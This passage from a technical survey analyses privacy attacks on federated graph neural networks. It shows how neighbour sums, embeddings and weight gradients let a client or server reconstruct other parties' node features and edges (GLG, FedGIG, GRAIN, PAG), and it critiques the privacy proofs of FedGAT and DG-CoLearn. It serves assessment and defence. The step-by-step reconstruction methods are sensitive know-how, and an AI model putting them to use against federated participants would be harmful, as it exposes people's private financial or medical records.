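In the banking example the client knows $B$, because both banks record the payments between them. If $B$ also has full column rank, which means that no column is a combination of the others, only one $X$ fits the sums:

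$$X=(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top S.$$

The client then has everyone's exact features, without using an auxiliary graph or any training. An earlier method, FedGCN, encrypts the addition, which hides the separate vectors from the server, but the client still decrypts the same sum.

Full column rank requires at least as many sums as outside nodes, so one party's nodes can be more exposed than the other's. If 1,000 customers of a large bank deal with 50 customers of a small one, the large bank has 1,000 equations for 50 unknown vectors and can probably solve them. With only 50 equations for 1,000 unknown vectors, the small bank can't recover all of them.

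| Outside neighbours of each boundary node | Unknown people | Rank of $B$ | What the client can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 1 | a's features, which are the sum itself |
| {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c} | 3 | 3 | Everyone's features |
| {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d}, {a, d} | 4 | 3 | Nobody's features for certain |

In the second row, each sum hides its two parts when taken alone. But if $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the three sums in order, then

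$$x_a=\frac{s_1-s_2+s_3}{2}.$$

For example, suppose the features are deposits and account age, and a has (4, 1), b has (0, 2) and c has (1, 0). The client receives (4, 3), (1, 2) and (5, 1), and the formula returns a's features, (4, 1).

The four people in the third row are safer. Adding any vector to the features of a and c and subtracting it from those of b and d leaves all four sums unchanged, so the client can't tell the true features from infinitely many others. But if the client learns the features of any one of the four, perhaps because that person is also its customer, it can work out the other three.

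A client that can't recover everyone's features may still recover some people's. If one node has the outside neighbours {a, b, c} and another has {b, c}, the difference between the two sums is a's feature vector, while b and c stay hidden. In general, the client can compute person $j$'s features exactly when some combination of the rows of $B$ has a 1 in column $j$ and zeros elsewhere. An assessor who knows the graph can check this condition for every person before anyone sends a sum, but counting the neighbours in each sum isn't enough to check it.

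### When features are sparse or the neighbours are unknown

The rank condition allows features to be any numbers, but real features are more restricted. Suppose the four people in the last row of the table made 4, 0, 1 and 2 cash deposits. The client receives the sums 4, 1, 3 and 6. Deposit counts are whole numbers and can't be negative, so they must be either the true counts or 3, 1, 0 and 3.

The sums reveal even more when the features are yes-or-no. If two people's values sum to 0 or 2, both values are known. For the four people above, 14 of the 16 possible combinations of values can be recovered from their sums. The other two, in which a and c have one value and b and d have the other, give the same sums as each other.

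Sparse features make these exceptions rare. If each paper in Cora had 20 of the 1,433 possible words, and words occurred independently, the client would fail to resolve about half a word on average for a group of four papers in this arrangement. The real number would be somewhat higher because words in related papers don't occur independently. From a single sum over two papers with 20 words each, the client can tell that at least 97% of the possible words are missing from both.

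A client that doesn't know $B$ is in a weaker position. If the features can be any numbers, it can't use the sums alone to rule out a graph in which each of its boundary nodes has just one outside neighbour, whose features equal that node's sum.

However, features can reveal the number of neighbours. Models often represent a category, such as personal, business or charity account, by three numbers, one of which is 1 and the others 0. In a neighbour sum, these three numbers add up to the number of neighbours. A client that sees (1, 0, 0) therefore knows that the sum covers only one neighbour and is that neighbour's raw record. In horizontal learning, the clients use the same kinds of features, so they know which numbers represent the category.

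### Two published safety arguments

Graph attention networks are difficult to train with neighbour sums because the weight of each neighbour changes every round. *FedGAT* (Ambekar, Yao and colleagues, 2024) approximates these weights with a polynomial. Before training, every client uploads its node features, and the server computes several matrices for each node and sends them to the client that holds that node. The client can use these matrices to calculate the approximate attention for any model weights. On Cora, with ten clients that have different label mixes, *FedGAT* reaches an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for central training and 0.68 when clients drop cross-client edges.

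Ambekar and colleagues argue that multiplying two of these matrices gives only twice the sum of the neighbours' features, so individuals stay hidden if a node has more than one neighbour at other clients. If there is only one, the system must drop that neighbour, which loses an edge. This rule doesn't address overlapping sets. In the example with {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, every node has two outside neighbours, so the rule drops none of them.

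The other matrices contain a more serious leak. For each feature $s$ of node $i$'s neighbours, the client receives

$$M_i(s)=\sum_j h_j(s)\,U_j,$$

where $h_j(s)$ is neighbour $j$'s value and $U_j$ is a matrix that the server keeps secret. The server chooses these matrices so that $U_jU_j=U_j$ and $U_jU_k=0$ for different neighbours. The client can then raise $M_i(s)$ to any power without mixing the neighbours' values, which is how it evaluates the polynomial.

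The same property lets the client separate the neighbours' values. Using FedGAT's formulas, it can compute the sum of the values, the sum of their squares, and the sums of higher powers. If two neighbours made 2 and 5 deposits, the client gets 7 and 29, and no other pair of numbers fits both. The client can also get the values directly from the eigenvalues of $M_i(s)$. Each $U_j$ has rank one, so the non-zero eigenvalues are the neighbours' non-zero values of feature $s$.

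The client can tell which values belong to the same neighbour because the matrices for all features have the same eigenvectors. It finds these eigenvectors from a random combination of the matrices, then uses them to read each neighbour's value from every matrix. This gives it the complete feature vector of every neighbour from one node's matrices, for any number of neighbours and without the secret $U_j$. The client doesn't learn the order of the neighbours, but it can recognise its own customers among them, and the rest belong to other clients.

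Ambekar and colleagues list formalising and testing their privacy guarantees as future work, and this is a good reason to do both before anyone uses the method. Their lower-overhead variant, Vector FedGAT, would need a separate check. The server also receives all features in raw form unless the clients encrypt them, which Ambekar and colleagues suggest but don't implement.

*DG-CoLearn* makes stronger assumptions. Its trusted server knows the entire graph, and clients aren't supposed to know which of their nodes have outside neighbours, or how many. After a client has aggregated over its own edges, the server sends a correction for each boundary node. For the first layer this is

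$$\delta_i=\sum_{j\in\widehat{\mathcal N}_i}x_j,$$

where $\widehat{\mathcal N}_i$ is the set of node $i$'s outside neighbours and $x_j$ is the raw feature vector of node $j$. The proof observes that infinitely many sets of vectors have the same sum, or a very large number if the features are discrete. A client without side information therefore can't determine the number, identity or features of the neighbours.

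This is correct for a single sum of unrestricted features, but the condition about side information rules out many cases. A category like the account type above would reveal the number of neighbours. The client also learns from a non-zero correction that the node has an outside neighbour, which the design is meant to hide.

The proof doesn't protect a node's raw features when a neighbour sum contains only that node. It includes a case, labelled degenerate, in which two colluding clients recover the features because both of their sums consist of the same single node. But either client could read the features from its own sum without colluding. In the paper's illustration of a cross-client edge, each of the two nodes has only one outside neighbour.

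Lone neighbours may well be common in practice, because *DG-CoLearn* divides the graph to keep cross-client edges rare. On DBLP5, one of its citation networks, about 25 of some 42,000 edges (0.06%) cross between clients. Unless these are concentrated at a few hubs, most of the nodes involved will have a single outside neighbour. This split reduces communication, but it also weakens the protection that comes from summing over several neighbours.

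For overlapping neighbours, the proof covers only two colluding clients whose sums share one person. According to its count of equations and unknowns, the clients can't solve the system when the sizes of their two neighbour sets add up to more than three. The count doesn't extend to larger overlaps, such as {a, b, c} and {b, c}, where subtracting one sum from the other still reveals a. The proof also doesn't cover three or more sums together, though a single client with three boundary nodes could receive the sums in the earlier example. The client would have to know or guess which neighbours those sums share in order to use them.

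The method is also meant for graphs that change over time, which creates another way to recover a record by subtraction. If a customer gains one outside partner between two updates and the existing partners' features stay the same, the difference between the two corrections is the new partner's raw record.

Finally, *DG-CoLearn* compares the amount of data a client receives with the much larger number of possible edges in another client's graph. This supports the claim that the client can't rebuild the whole subgraph. But the stated goal also includes keeping node features private, and a client could fail to rebuild the graph and still recover the features of every node at its boundary.

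The correction for the second layer reveals even more. If nodes $i$ and $j$ are each other's only outside neighbours, client $i$ can subtract the features it already knows to get the first-layer embedding of $j$. This embedding also contains information about people with whom the client has no direct link. How much the client can learn about them depends on whether it can invert the embedding.

### Working back from an embedding

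An attacker who knows the model's weights can treat the unknown features as something to adjust. It starts with a guess $x'$, runs the model, compares the result with the received embedding $h$, and changes the guess to reduce the difference:

$$\hat x=\arg\min_{x'}\left\|f(x')-h\right\|^2.$$

Here $f$ is the model with the edges, the neighbours' features and everything else the attacker knows or assumes held fixed. This resembles the search for a graph in an earlier section, except that the unknowns are features. A client in horizontal learning can run it, but the server in the vertical arrangement can't run it directly because it lacks the weights.

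A close match doesn't guarantee that the guess is right, because different features may give the same embedding. How often this happens depends on the width of the embedding, the activation function and the number of layers.

A wider embedding can reveal more about a node's features. In the three-account example, account 2's embedding was 0.97. An attacker who knows the edges, the weights and the features of accounts 1 and 3 can work out that account 2's deposits minus its age is −2, but that fits (0, 2), (1, 3) and many other records. If the embedding had a second number, with weights of 1 and 1, the attacker would also learn that deposits and age add up to 2. Only (0, 2) fits both.

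An embedding narrower than the feature vector therefore can't determine unrestricted features. Sparse features are again an exception. Compressed sensing theory shows that a vector with 20 non-zero entries out of 1,433 can often be recovered from a few hundred random combinations of its entries, so a narrow embedding may contain more information about sparse features than its width suggests. An embedding of 16 numbers would still be too small for reliable reconstruction.

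**Activation functions.** Where ReLU outputs zero, the attacker learns only that the input was not positive, which gives an inequality instead of an equation. If half of a 128-number embedding is zero, 64 equations remain. Other activation functions destroy much less information. The hyperbolic tangent, for instance, maps every number to a different value between −1 and 1, so an attacker can invert it exactly, except that rounding loses precision for inputs of large magnitude.

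This matters for FedGAT, which lets clients see one another's embeddings after the first layer. Ambekar and colleagues justify this by saying that the update is highly nonlinear and therefore difficult to invert, but nonlinearity alone doesn't make a function hard to invert. *DG-CoLearn* gives better reasons: ReLU loses information, and the client doesn't know how many neighbours the other client has averaged. These rule out guaranteed exact recovery, but a good estimate may be enough for an attacker.

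**Depth.** Aggregation can erase the differences between accounts. If two accounts have an edge only to each other, Kipf and Welling's formula gives both the average of their vectors, so one layer leaves nothing to distinguish them. In the three-account example, the difference between account 2 and its neighbours survives, but each layer shrinks one such pattern of differences by a factor of six, or 7,776 over five layers without activation functions. An attacker with exact embeddings could reverse this shrinkage, but one who receives them rounded to three decimals would recover little of the pattern.

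Depth helps protect node features only if the attacker doesn't see embeddings from earlier layers. In Bourgerie and colleagues' collaborative scheme, clients exchange embeddings before every layer, so an attacker can work from the shallowest embeddings.

Adding layers also makes the model's predictions worse. Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding*, tested a related attack that infers from a model's predictions whether someone was in its training data. Going from two layers to six reduced the attack's accuracy on a graph convolutional network by 8%. Beyond eight layers, none of the models they tested could make useful predictions.

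### A reconstruction test on bank data

Guo and colleagues tried the optimisation attack on their own system, using a synthetic network of about 515,000 accounts divided among four clients. The attacker knows which client holds the target and also knows some of the nodes and edges at other clients. It adjusts a candidate feature vector until the resulting embedding is as close as possible to the one it received.

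The reconstruction error rose as the embeddings included more neighbours one and two steps away. This is expected, because the target's own features then make up a smaller part of the embedding. In every configuration, the error was also larger than the average distance to the nearest 1% of other accounts, which is about 5,000 accounts in this network. The reconstruction was therefore typically further from the truth than the records of thousands of other people.

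The result is encouraging, but the comparison can't show that the embedding is safe. The attacker doesn't know which 5,000 accounts are nearest to the target, so it couldn't achieve that error by guessing. The relevant baseline is again the attacker's best estimate without the embedding, and the attack could still beat it.

The error is also averaged over features, so it could hide one sensitive attribute that the attack recovers well. The test covers an attack on only one embedding, but each further embedding that an observer saves may add equations about the same record. Guo and colleagues' method limits this by sharing embeddings infrequently. It can also add noise under a guarantee called metric differential privacy, which a later section covers.

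A model can sample up to 100 neighbours per account, but an account with two neighbours still has only two. The average reconstruction error can therefore look safe while people with few relationships remain exposed. An assessor should report the error separately for nodes with one neighbour, two neighbours, and so on.

### Learning to predict attributes

An attacker who doesn't know the model's weights can train a decoder on an auxiliary graph, as in the attacks on edges, but to output node features instead. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) used a decoder only to recover a graph's structure and left the reconstruction of node features for future work. The survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) notes that suitable auxiliary graphs or attributes may be unavailable in sensitive fields such as healthcare.

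Predicting one attribute is easier than reconstructing a whole record. Duddu and colleagues assumed that some users of a social network publish an attribute that others keep private. The attacker trains a classifier on the embeddings and attributes of the users who publish it, then applies the classifier to the embeddings of the rest. The experiments used 4,039 Facebook users, with gender as the hidden attribute, and 7,624 users of the music service LastFM, with location as the hidden attribute (18 possible values). The table gives the range of F1 scores across three kinds of classifier.

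| Hidden attribute | DeepWalk embeddings | Node2Vec embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, Facebook | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Location, LastFM | 0.61–0.65 | 0.80–0.83 |

When the attacker's share of the data rose from 30% to 50%, the best LastFM score reached 0.86, while the Facebook scores hardly changed.

DeepWalk and Node2Vec build embeddings from random walks along the edges and never use the users' attributes, such as gender and location. The classifier can still infer location on LastFM because people in the same country tend to follow each other, so their positions in the network are similar. A company that shares embeddings could therefore reveal its users' locations even if it had never collected them.

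The same fact means the experiment doesn't test whether someone can extract the features that went into a graph neural network's embeddings. Duddu and colleagues also don't compare their scores with those from guessing the most common class or copying the attributes of a user's friends, and the imputation results discussed earlier suggest that such baselines can be strong. Gender has mainly two common values, so a score of around 0.6 might reflect little leakage. The location scores are more worrying, though an attacker who already had the friendship graph might do about as well without the embeddings.

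Sharing a neighbour generator instead of embeddings doesn't remove the risk. *Is Sharing Neighbor Generator in Federated Graph Learning Safe?* examines both approaches and proposes an attack called PAG, in which a participant tries to reconstruct other clients' node attributes and links. An assessor should compare a generator's outputs with its training records, especially those of unusual people.

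### A server that steers the client's model

All these attackers analyse messages that an honest protocol produces. In split learning, a malicious server could instead send back false cut-layer gradients. It would train its own encoder and decoder on auxiliary data, then choose gradients that make the client's layers imitate that encoder. After that, the server's decoder can reconstruct private inputs from the client's embeddings.

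Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi demonstrated this attack, known as feature-space hijacking, on images in *Unleashing the Tiger* (2021). None of the graph studies discussed here tests it. Its success on images is a reason for concern but does not show that it works on graph models.

Aggregation would make the server's task harder, because a node's embedding mixes several people's features and the server can't change the edges. The choice of model could matter. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from those of its neighbours, so the server could in principle send false gradients that train the client's first layer to ignore the neighbours and pass on the node's own features. Kipf and Welling's network applies the same weights to a node and its neighbours, so the server can't do this. Someone would need to try the attack on both models before anyone could rely on this difference.

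## Reading node data out of weight gradients

In horizontal federated graph learning, a client can keep its features, edges and embeddings to itself but still sends the server a weight gradient or updated parameters. If the client computes these from a single node, the server may be able to recover that node's input with a simple division, even though they concern the model and seem less personal than an embedding.

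### One division for one node

For a single node, the first layer computes $z=Wa+b$ before the activation function. Here $a$ is the node's input after aggregation, and $b$ is a vector of biases, constants that training adjusts along with the weights (the formula in the first section left them out). Each entry $z_i$ belongs to one hidden unit, and $W_i$ is that unit's row of weights. Let $\delta_i=\partial\ell/\partial z_i$ be the error at unit $i$, which measures how the loss $\ell$ responds to a small change in $z_i$. The chain rule gives

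$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_i}=\delta_i\,a,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i}=\delta_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{\partial \ell/\partial W_i}{\partial \ell/\partial b_i}\quad\text{if }\delta_i\neq 0.$$

Suppose the input is (0.5, 1.0, 0) and the error is 0.2. The client sends the weight gradient (0.1, 0.2, 0) and the bias gradient 0.2. The server divides the first by the second to recover the input, without needing to know the loss function or the activation function. Removing the biases would hide only the scale of the input, because the weight gradient would still be a multiple of the input.

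With two nodes in the batch, the client adds up their gradients, and the division gives

$$\frac{\delta_1a_1+\delta_2a_2}{\delta_1+\delta_2},$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are now the two nodes' errors at the same unit. Suppose the second node's input is (1, 0, 1). The table shows two possible errors for it.

| Second node's error | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Result of the division |
|---|---|---|---|
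| 0.3 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.8, 0.4, 0.6) |
| −0.1 | (0, 0.2, −0.1) | 0.1 | (0, 2, −1) |

In the first row, the result is 40% of the first input and 60% of the second. In the second row, the errors have opposite signs, and the result contains a negative number although neither input does. The server can't undo the mixture from one unit, because it doesn't have the separate errors.

Other units give other mixtures of the same inputs, and a layer may have hundreds of units. Drencheva and colleagues use these mixtures to rebuild whole graphs (the next section covers their attack and another called GraphDLG). If a ReLU unit's output happens to be zero for every node in the batch except one, the other nodes contribute nothing to that unit's gradient, and the division gives the remaining node's input exactly.

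### What the input contains

*Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sinha, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this division to graph models. In Kipf and Welling's network, the division recovers the aggregate over the node and its neighbours. For account 1 in the three-account example, this aggregate is about (2, 1.32), which many combinations of records for accounts 1 and 2 could produce.

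GraphSAGE reveals more because it has separate weights for a node's own vector and for the average of its neighbours' vectors. The server can divide each weight gradient by the bias gradient to get account 1's own record, (4, 1), and its neighbours' average, (0, 2). Account 1's only neighbour is account 2, so this average is account 2's raw record.

The proof covers a single layer. In a network with two aggregating layers, the prediction for one target node also depends on its neighbours' first-layer embeddings, which are computed with the same weights as its own. The first-layer gradient is then a sum over the target and its neighbours, so the division gives a mixture of their inputs even for a batch of one. The division is still exact at the last layer, but the input there consists of embeddings, which the server would have to invert as in the previous section.

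GraphSAGE again makes the server's task easier, because it computes the prediction by applying different weights to the target's own embedding and to those of its neighbours. The server knows these weights, so it can estimate how the mixture of features varies from unit to unit and separate the target's features from the rest. Kipf and Welling's network applies the same weights to the target and its neighbours, so the mixture may be nearly the same in every unit.

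The server learns even more if it gets a separate gradient for each node, for example from a client that trains on one node at a time. In the single-layer case, it can then compute the whole matrix $X^{\text{agg}}=\hat A X$, where $\hat A$ contains the aggregation weights. Sinha and colleagues show what follows for different kinds of prior knowledge:

- A server that knows the features can compute $\hat A=X^{\text{agg}}X^{+}$, where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$. This requires that no node's feature vector is a combination of the others, so there must be at least as many features as nodes.
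- A server that knows the edges can compute $X=\hat A^{-1}X^{\text{agg}}$ if $\hat A$ has an inverse. It has one in the three-account example, but not for two accounts that have an edge only to each other.
- With GraphSAGE, the server gets both $X$ and $X^{\text{agg}}$ from the gradients, so it can compute the edges without any prior knowledge. The published statement leaves out the condition on the features, but the calculation needs it here too.

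Clients usually send one gradient for a whole batch, so this is close to the worst case. The division also becomes less reliable if a client takes several training steps before sending its parameters, because the update then mixes gradients computed with different weights.

### Guessing a graph that gives the same gradient

When division fails, the server can search for data that would have produced the gradient it received. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method, called gradient matching, in research on images in 2019 under the name Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG). The server starts with random features and edges, runs the model on them and computes the gradient that a client with this data would have sent. It then repeatedly adjusts the features and edges to bring the computed gradient closer to the received one. The method resembles the search for a graph that matches received embeddings,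 but a single gradient may cover many nodes.

Sinha and colleagues' version is called Graph Leakage from Gradients, or GLG. Let $g$ be the received gradient and $g'$ the gradient from the guessed features $X'$ and guessed edges $A'$. GLG minimises

$$1-\frac{g\cdot g'}{\|g\|\,\|g'\|}\;+\;\alpha\sum_{i<j}A'_{ij}\,\|u_i-u_j\|^2\;+\;\beta\,\|A'\|_F^2,$$

where $u_i$ is node $i$'s guessed feature vector divided by the square root of its number of neighbours in the guessed graph. The first term is zero when the gradients point in the same direction. The smoothness term penalises edges between nodes with different features, so it builds in an assumption of homophily. The last term keeps the entries of $A'$ small, which favours graphs with few edges. In the experiments $\alpha=10^{-9}$ and $\beta=10^{-7}$, and much larger values made the attack considerably worse. Sinha and colleagues chose these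 values by searching for the best results. A real attacker can't check its results against the true graph, so it would have to tune the values on a graph of its own.

The search changes $A'$ in small steps, so it treats the entries as real numbers. After each step, GLG replaces negative entries with 0 and entries above 1 with 1. At the end, it draws each edge at random, using the entry as the probability. A pair of nodes with an entry of 0.9 therefore has a 10% chance of getting no edge. An attacker who knows roughly how many edges the graph has could avoid this randomness by keeping that many of the largest entries.

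GLG can read the label of a single node or graph from the signs of the errors, much as an attacker can with cut-layer gradients, so it doesn't need to guess the label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error at the final score is negative only for the true class.

### What GLG recovers

Sinha and colleagues tested the attack on a network of Facebook pages and one of GitHub developers. The developers' features come from their location, employer, email address and starred projects. The models had two layers of 100 units, random weights and a sigmoid activation. A sigmoid is smooth, which suits a search that follows small changes in the gradient. The same search might do worse with ReLU because its slope is constant on either side of zero.

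The table gives the results from the revised version of the paper, first for Facebook and then for GitHub. The feature error is $\|x'-x\|/\|x\|$, where $x$ is the true feature vector and $x'$ is the attacker's guess, so an attacker who guessed zero for every feature would have an error of 1.

| Server receives a gradient for | Attacker already has | Measure | GraphSAGE | Kipf–Welling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
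| One target node | Nothing | Feature error | 0.003, 0.003 | 0.81, 1.27 |
| Each node separately | Features | Edge precision | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.85, 0.87 |
| Each node separately | Edges | Feature error | below 0.0001 | 0.07, 0.09 |
| Each node separately | Nothing | Feature error | 0.002, 0.002 | 1.39, 0.58 |
| Each node separately | Nothing | Edge precision | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.83 |
| A whole graph | Features | Edge precision | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.97, 0.97 |
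| A whole graph | Edges | Feature error | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.61, 0.59 |
| A whole graph | Nothing | Feature error | 0.58, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.61 |
| A whole graph | Nothing | Edge precision | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.98 |

The first five rows are for node classification, where each node has its own label. GraphSAGE leaked nearly everything. Kipf and Welling's network protected the features fairly well unless the attacker knew the edges. For a single target node on GitHub, the attack did worse on average than guessing zeros, although its best result among 20 nodes had an error of 0.18. On the same dataset, the error fell as the network got wider, so a Kipf–Welling network with more than 100 units may leak more than the table shows.

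The last four rows are for graph classification, in which the whole graph has one label. An attacker with the features recovered the edges almost perfectly from both networks. For GraphSAGE, Sinha and colleagues also derive this result exactly. Let $E$ contain the errors for all nodes and hidden units. The two weight gradients are

$$G_{\text{own}}=E^\top X,\qquad G_{\text{neighbours}}=E^\top\hat A X.$$

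If the features of different nodes are linearly independent, the attacker can compute $E$ from the first equation and then $\hat A$ from the second. The second step also requires the nodes' error vectors to be linearly independent, a condition that the published proposition doesn't mention. The layer therefore needs at least as many units as the graph has nodes.

The tested design helps to meet this condition. After the last graph layer, the model joins the embeddings of all nodes into one vector and applies a final layer with separate weights for each position, so the errors differ from node to node. Many graph classifiers instead add up or average the embeddings, so the final layer treats all nodes alike. The nodes' errors would then be much more similar, and the nodes would probably be harder to tell apart. The precision of 97% or more in the table may not carry over to such a model.

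GLG did much better than DLG at finding edges from whole-graph gradients. When the attacker had the features, DLG's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.53, close to guessing. The smoothness and sparsity terms can't explain most of this gap, since GLG without them still reached an AUC of 0.977 on one example with Kipf and Welling's network. The terms mainly reduced false alarms, raising precision from 0.86 to 1 in that example. For separate node gradients without prior knowledge, they raised precision from 0.65 to 0.75 on Facebook and from 0.72 to 0.83 on GitHub.

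**Batch size.** The next table shows how GLG's average feature error changes with the number of target nodes or graphs in a batch. All results use GraphSAGE, and the synthetic data have random features.

| Data | 5 in batch | 20 in batch | 50 in batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target nodes, synthetic | 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Target nodes, Facebook | 0.009 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Target nodes, GitHub | 0.28 | 1.26 | 1.32 |
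| Whole synthetic graphs, attacker has the edges | 0.22–0.25 | 0.82–0.89 | 1.19–1.21 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the attack can reconstruct private data accurately even from batches of 50, but only the results for synthetic target nodes clearly support this. On GitHub, and for whole graphs, the attack did worse than guessing zeros. The Facebook figures for batches of 20 and 50 can't be right as printed, because the lowest errors (0.28 and 0.65) are higher than the averages. The results don't prove that large batches are safe either, because the attack optimised all the nodes or graphs in a batch together, and Sinha and colleagues point out that better methods exist for separating large batches of images.

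**Number of features.** Results on small graphs are consistent with the condition that the features of different nodes must be independent. The attacker knew the node features and tried to recover the edges by attacking a GraphSAGE model. Molecules in the FRANKENSTEIN dataset have about 17 atoms and 780 features per atom, and the attack recovered their edges almost without error. Molecules in MUTAG have about 18 atoms but only seven features per atom, so the condition can't hold for most of them. The attack got at least 23% of the entries in their adjacency matrices wrong, while guessing that no atoms were joined would get only about 12% wrong.

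The attack's success also depends on the starting guess. For FRANKENSTEIN with no prior knowledge, random starting values gave a feature error of 0.66 and 38% wrong entries. Starting from 0.2 everywhere gave a feature error of 0.01 and got every edge right. An attacker can try several starts and keep the result that best matches the gradient, so a failed attack from a single start is weak evidence of safety.

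Even a rough reconstruction may be useful to an attacker. *Who Owns This Sample* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses GLG's objective to find out which client holds a particular person's record. The attacker is a client that intercepts other clients' gradients and reconstructs a graph for each client. It runs the shared model on these graphs and averages the embeddings for each class and client. It then assigns the person to the client whose average for the person's class is most similar to the person's own embedding. If the clients are hospitals, this could reveal where someone was a patient. Properly encrypted connections would keep other clients from intercepting the gradients, but the server could run the same attack.

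### Using what molecules look like

GLG only encourages sparse graphs and turns its guess into edges at the end. *FedGIG* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) imposes more of a graph's structure during the search. Its attack makes the guessed adjacency matrix symmetric and removes edges from a node to itself. It then keeps only the largest entries for each node, reducing the number to four or five as the search continues. Finally, it turns every entry of at least 0.5 into an edge and drops the others.

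FedGIG also uses a masked autoencoder, a model that learns to fill in missing edges. Xiao and colleagues trained it on other molecules from the same dataset so that it could complete common patterns such as rings and chains. The attacker therefore needs other suitable graphs to train it on.

On five molecule datasets, FedGIG's AUC was between 0.66 and 0.76, while DLG with rounded entries never exceeded 0.50. FedGIG's accuracy on MUTAG was 91%, only slightly better than the 88% or so from guessing that there are no edges. Jaccard similarity is more informative. It is the number of edges that the real and reconstructed graphs share, divided by the number that appear in either. FedGIG scored between 0.43 and 0.56, which would mean that about 61% to 71% of its predicted edges were correct if it predicted as many edges as each molecule has.

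The full attack reached a Jaccard similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.31 without the autoencoder and 0.10 without the constraints on the adjacency matrix, so the constraints matter more than the autoencoder. Xiao and colleagues don't test the autoencoder and constraints without the client's gradient. Molecules have much in common, so some of the correct edges may come from general chemistry rather than from the gradient.

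### Gradients that train a neighbour generator

Clients may also receive gradients that depend on other clients' records. *Subgraph Federated Learning with Missing Neighbor Generation* (2021) introduced FedSage+, which uses neighbour generators to replace the neighbours that a client can't see. Each client first hides some of its own nodes and all their edges, then trains its generator to recreate them. The generator learns what missing neighbours look like within that client, but those at other clients may be different.

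The clients therefore also train their generators on each other's data:

1. Client A sends embeddings of some of its nodes, along with its generator, to client B through the server.
2. Client B uses the generator to produce artificial neighbours for A's nodes.
3. For each artificial neighbour, B finds the real node in its own subgraph with the most similar features and computes the squared distance between the two feature vectors.
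4. B returns the gradient of this distance with respect to the generator's parameters, and A uses it to improve the generator.

The returned gradient can expose a real person's record directly. Suppose the generator produces one artificial neighbour $p$, the closest real record at client B is $x$, and the loss is $\|p-x\|^2$. If the generator's last layer has biases and no activation function, the gradient with respect to those biases is $2(p-x)$. Client A can compute $p$ by running its own generator, unless B adds randomness that A doesn't know. Subtracting half the gradient from $p$ then gives $x$. With $p=(3,1)$ and $x=(4,1)$, the gradient is $(-2,0)$, and the subtraction gives $(4,1)$.

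With more artificial neighbours in the batch, this calculation gives only the average of the matching real records. An attacker can get more information from the gradients for the other parameters through gradient matching. In PAG, the attack from *Is Sharing Neighbor Generator in Federated Graph Learning Safe?*, a participating client reconstructs the victim's node attributes by matching the generator gradients it receives. The client then trains a link prediction model on its own subgraph to infer the reconstructed nodes' edges. The paper supports the attack with theory and experiments.

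PAG reconstructs node attributes from the victim's gradients, then infers edges by applying patterns from the attacker's own graph to those attributes. If linked nodes at the victim have little in common, or if the reconstructed attributes are wrong, the inferred edges will probably be wrong too. An assessor should therefore score the attributes and edges separately, and compare the edge predictions with those the same link predictor makes from the true attributes.

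The result also depends on who adds up the gradients. *Deep Efficient Private Neighbor Generation for Subgraph Federated Learning* (2024) describes a version of FedSage+ in which client A receives the other clients' gradients and sums them itself, so it can attack each client separately. In FedSage+'s original pseudocode, the server sums the gradients before sending them to A. This makes A's attack harder when there are several other clients, but gives no protection when there is only one, and the server still sees each client's gradients separately.

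The accuracy gain from the generators may be too small to justify this risk. In FedSage+'s own tests with three clients, the generators raised accuracy from 86.6% to 86.9% on Cora and from 93.3% to 94.1% on a larger academic network. A team could measure the gain on its own data before deciding whether to train generators across clients at all or to use a private version (covered in a later section).

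## Rebuilding whole graphs from weight gradients

Gradient matching adjusts a random guess until its gradient is close to the observed one, and it can settle on the wrong graph. If node features take values from a known list, a server can instead test possible nodes one at a time and build the graph from those that pass. Drencheva and colleagues used this idea in GRAIN, presented at ICLR 2025. They call it the first gradient inversion attack on graphs, although Sinha and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues had released theirs by the end of 2024. Unlike those attacks, GRAIN is designed to recover every feature and edge exactly.

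### Testing whether a node could be in the gradient

Let $X$ contain the nodes' inputs to a layer, one row per node. Let $E$ contain the errors at $XW$, before aggregation, with a row per node and a column per hidden unit. The weight gradient is

$$G=X^\top E.$$

Each column of $G$ is a weighted sum of the nodes' inputs. If there are fewer nodes than input dimensions, the span of these columns (the set of all their weighted sums) can't cover the whole input space, so the server can rule out any candidate outside it.

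Suppose two nodes have the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their errors are 0.2 and 0.1 at one hidden unit, and −0.1 and 0.3 at another. The server receives the columns (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) and (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2), but not the inputs or the errors. In both columns the third number is the sum of the first two, so the same is true of every vector in their span. The server can therefore rule out the candidate (1, 0, 0). Both real inputs pass this test, but their sum, (1, 1, 2), also passes, although no node has these features.

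Because of rounding errors, even a real input may lie slightly outside the computed span, so the attack accepts any candidate whose distance from the span is below a threshold. The candidate (1, 0, 0) is 0.58 away, so the attack would reject it at any threshold from 0.0001 to 0.01. Thresholds in that range gave nearly the same results on molecules.

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) introduced this span test for text, where the candidates are the words and word fragments in a language model's vocabulary. The paper proves that a random vector almost never passes. But the possible nodes of a graph have a regular structure, so false candidates pass more often. Suppose two numbers encode an atom's element and two more encode its number of bonds. A carbon with one bond is then (1, 0, 1, 0), a carbon with two bonds is (1, 0, 0, 1) and a nitrogen with one bond is (0, 1, 1, 0). Adding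 the last two and subtracting the first gives (0, 1, 0, 1), a nitrogen with two bonds. If a molecule contains the first three atoms, this fourth one passes the test even when it isn't in the molecule.

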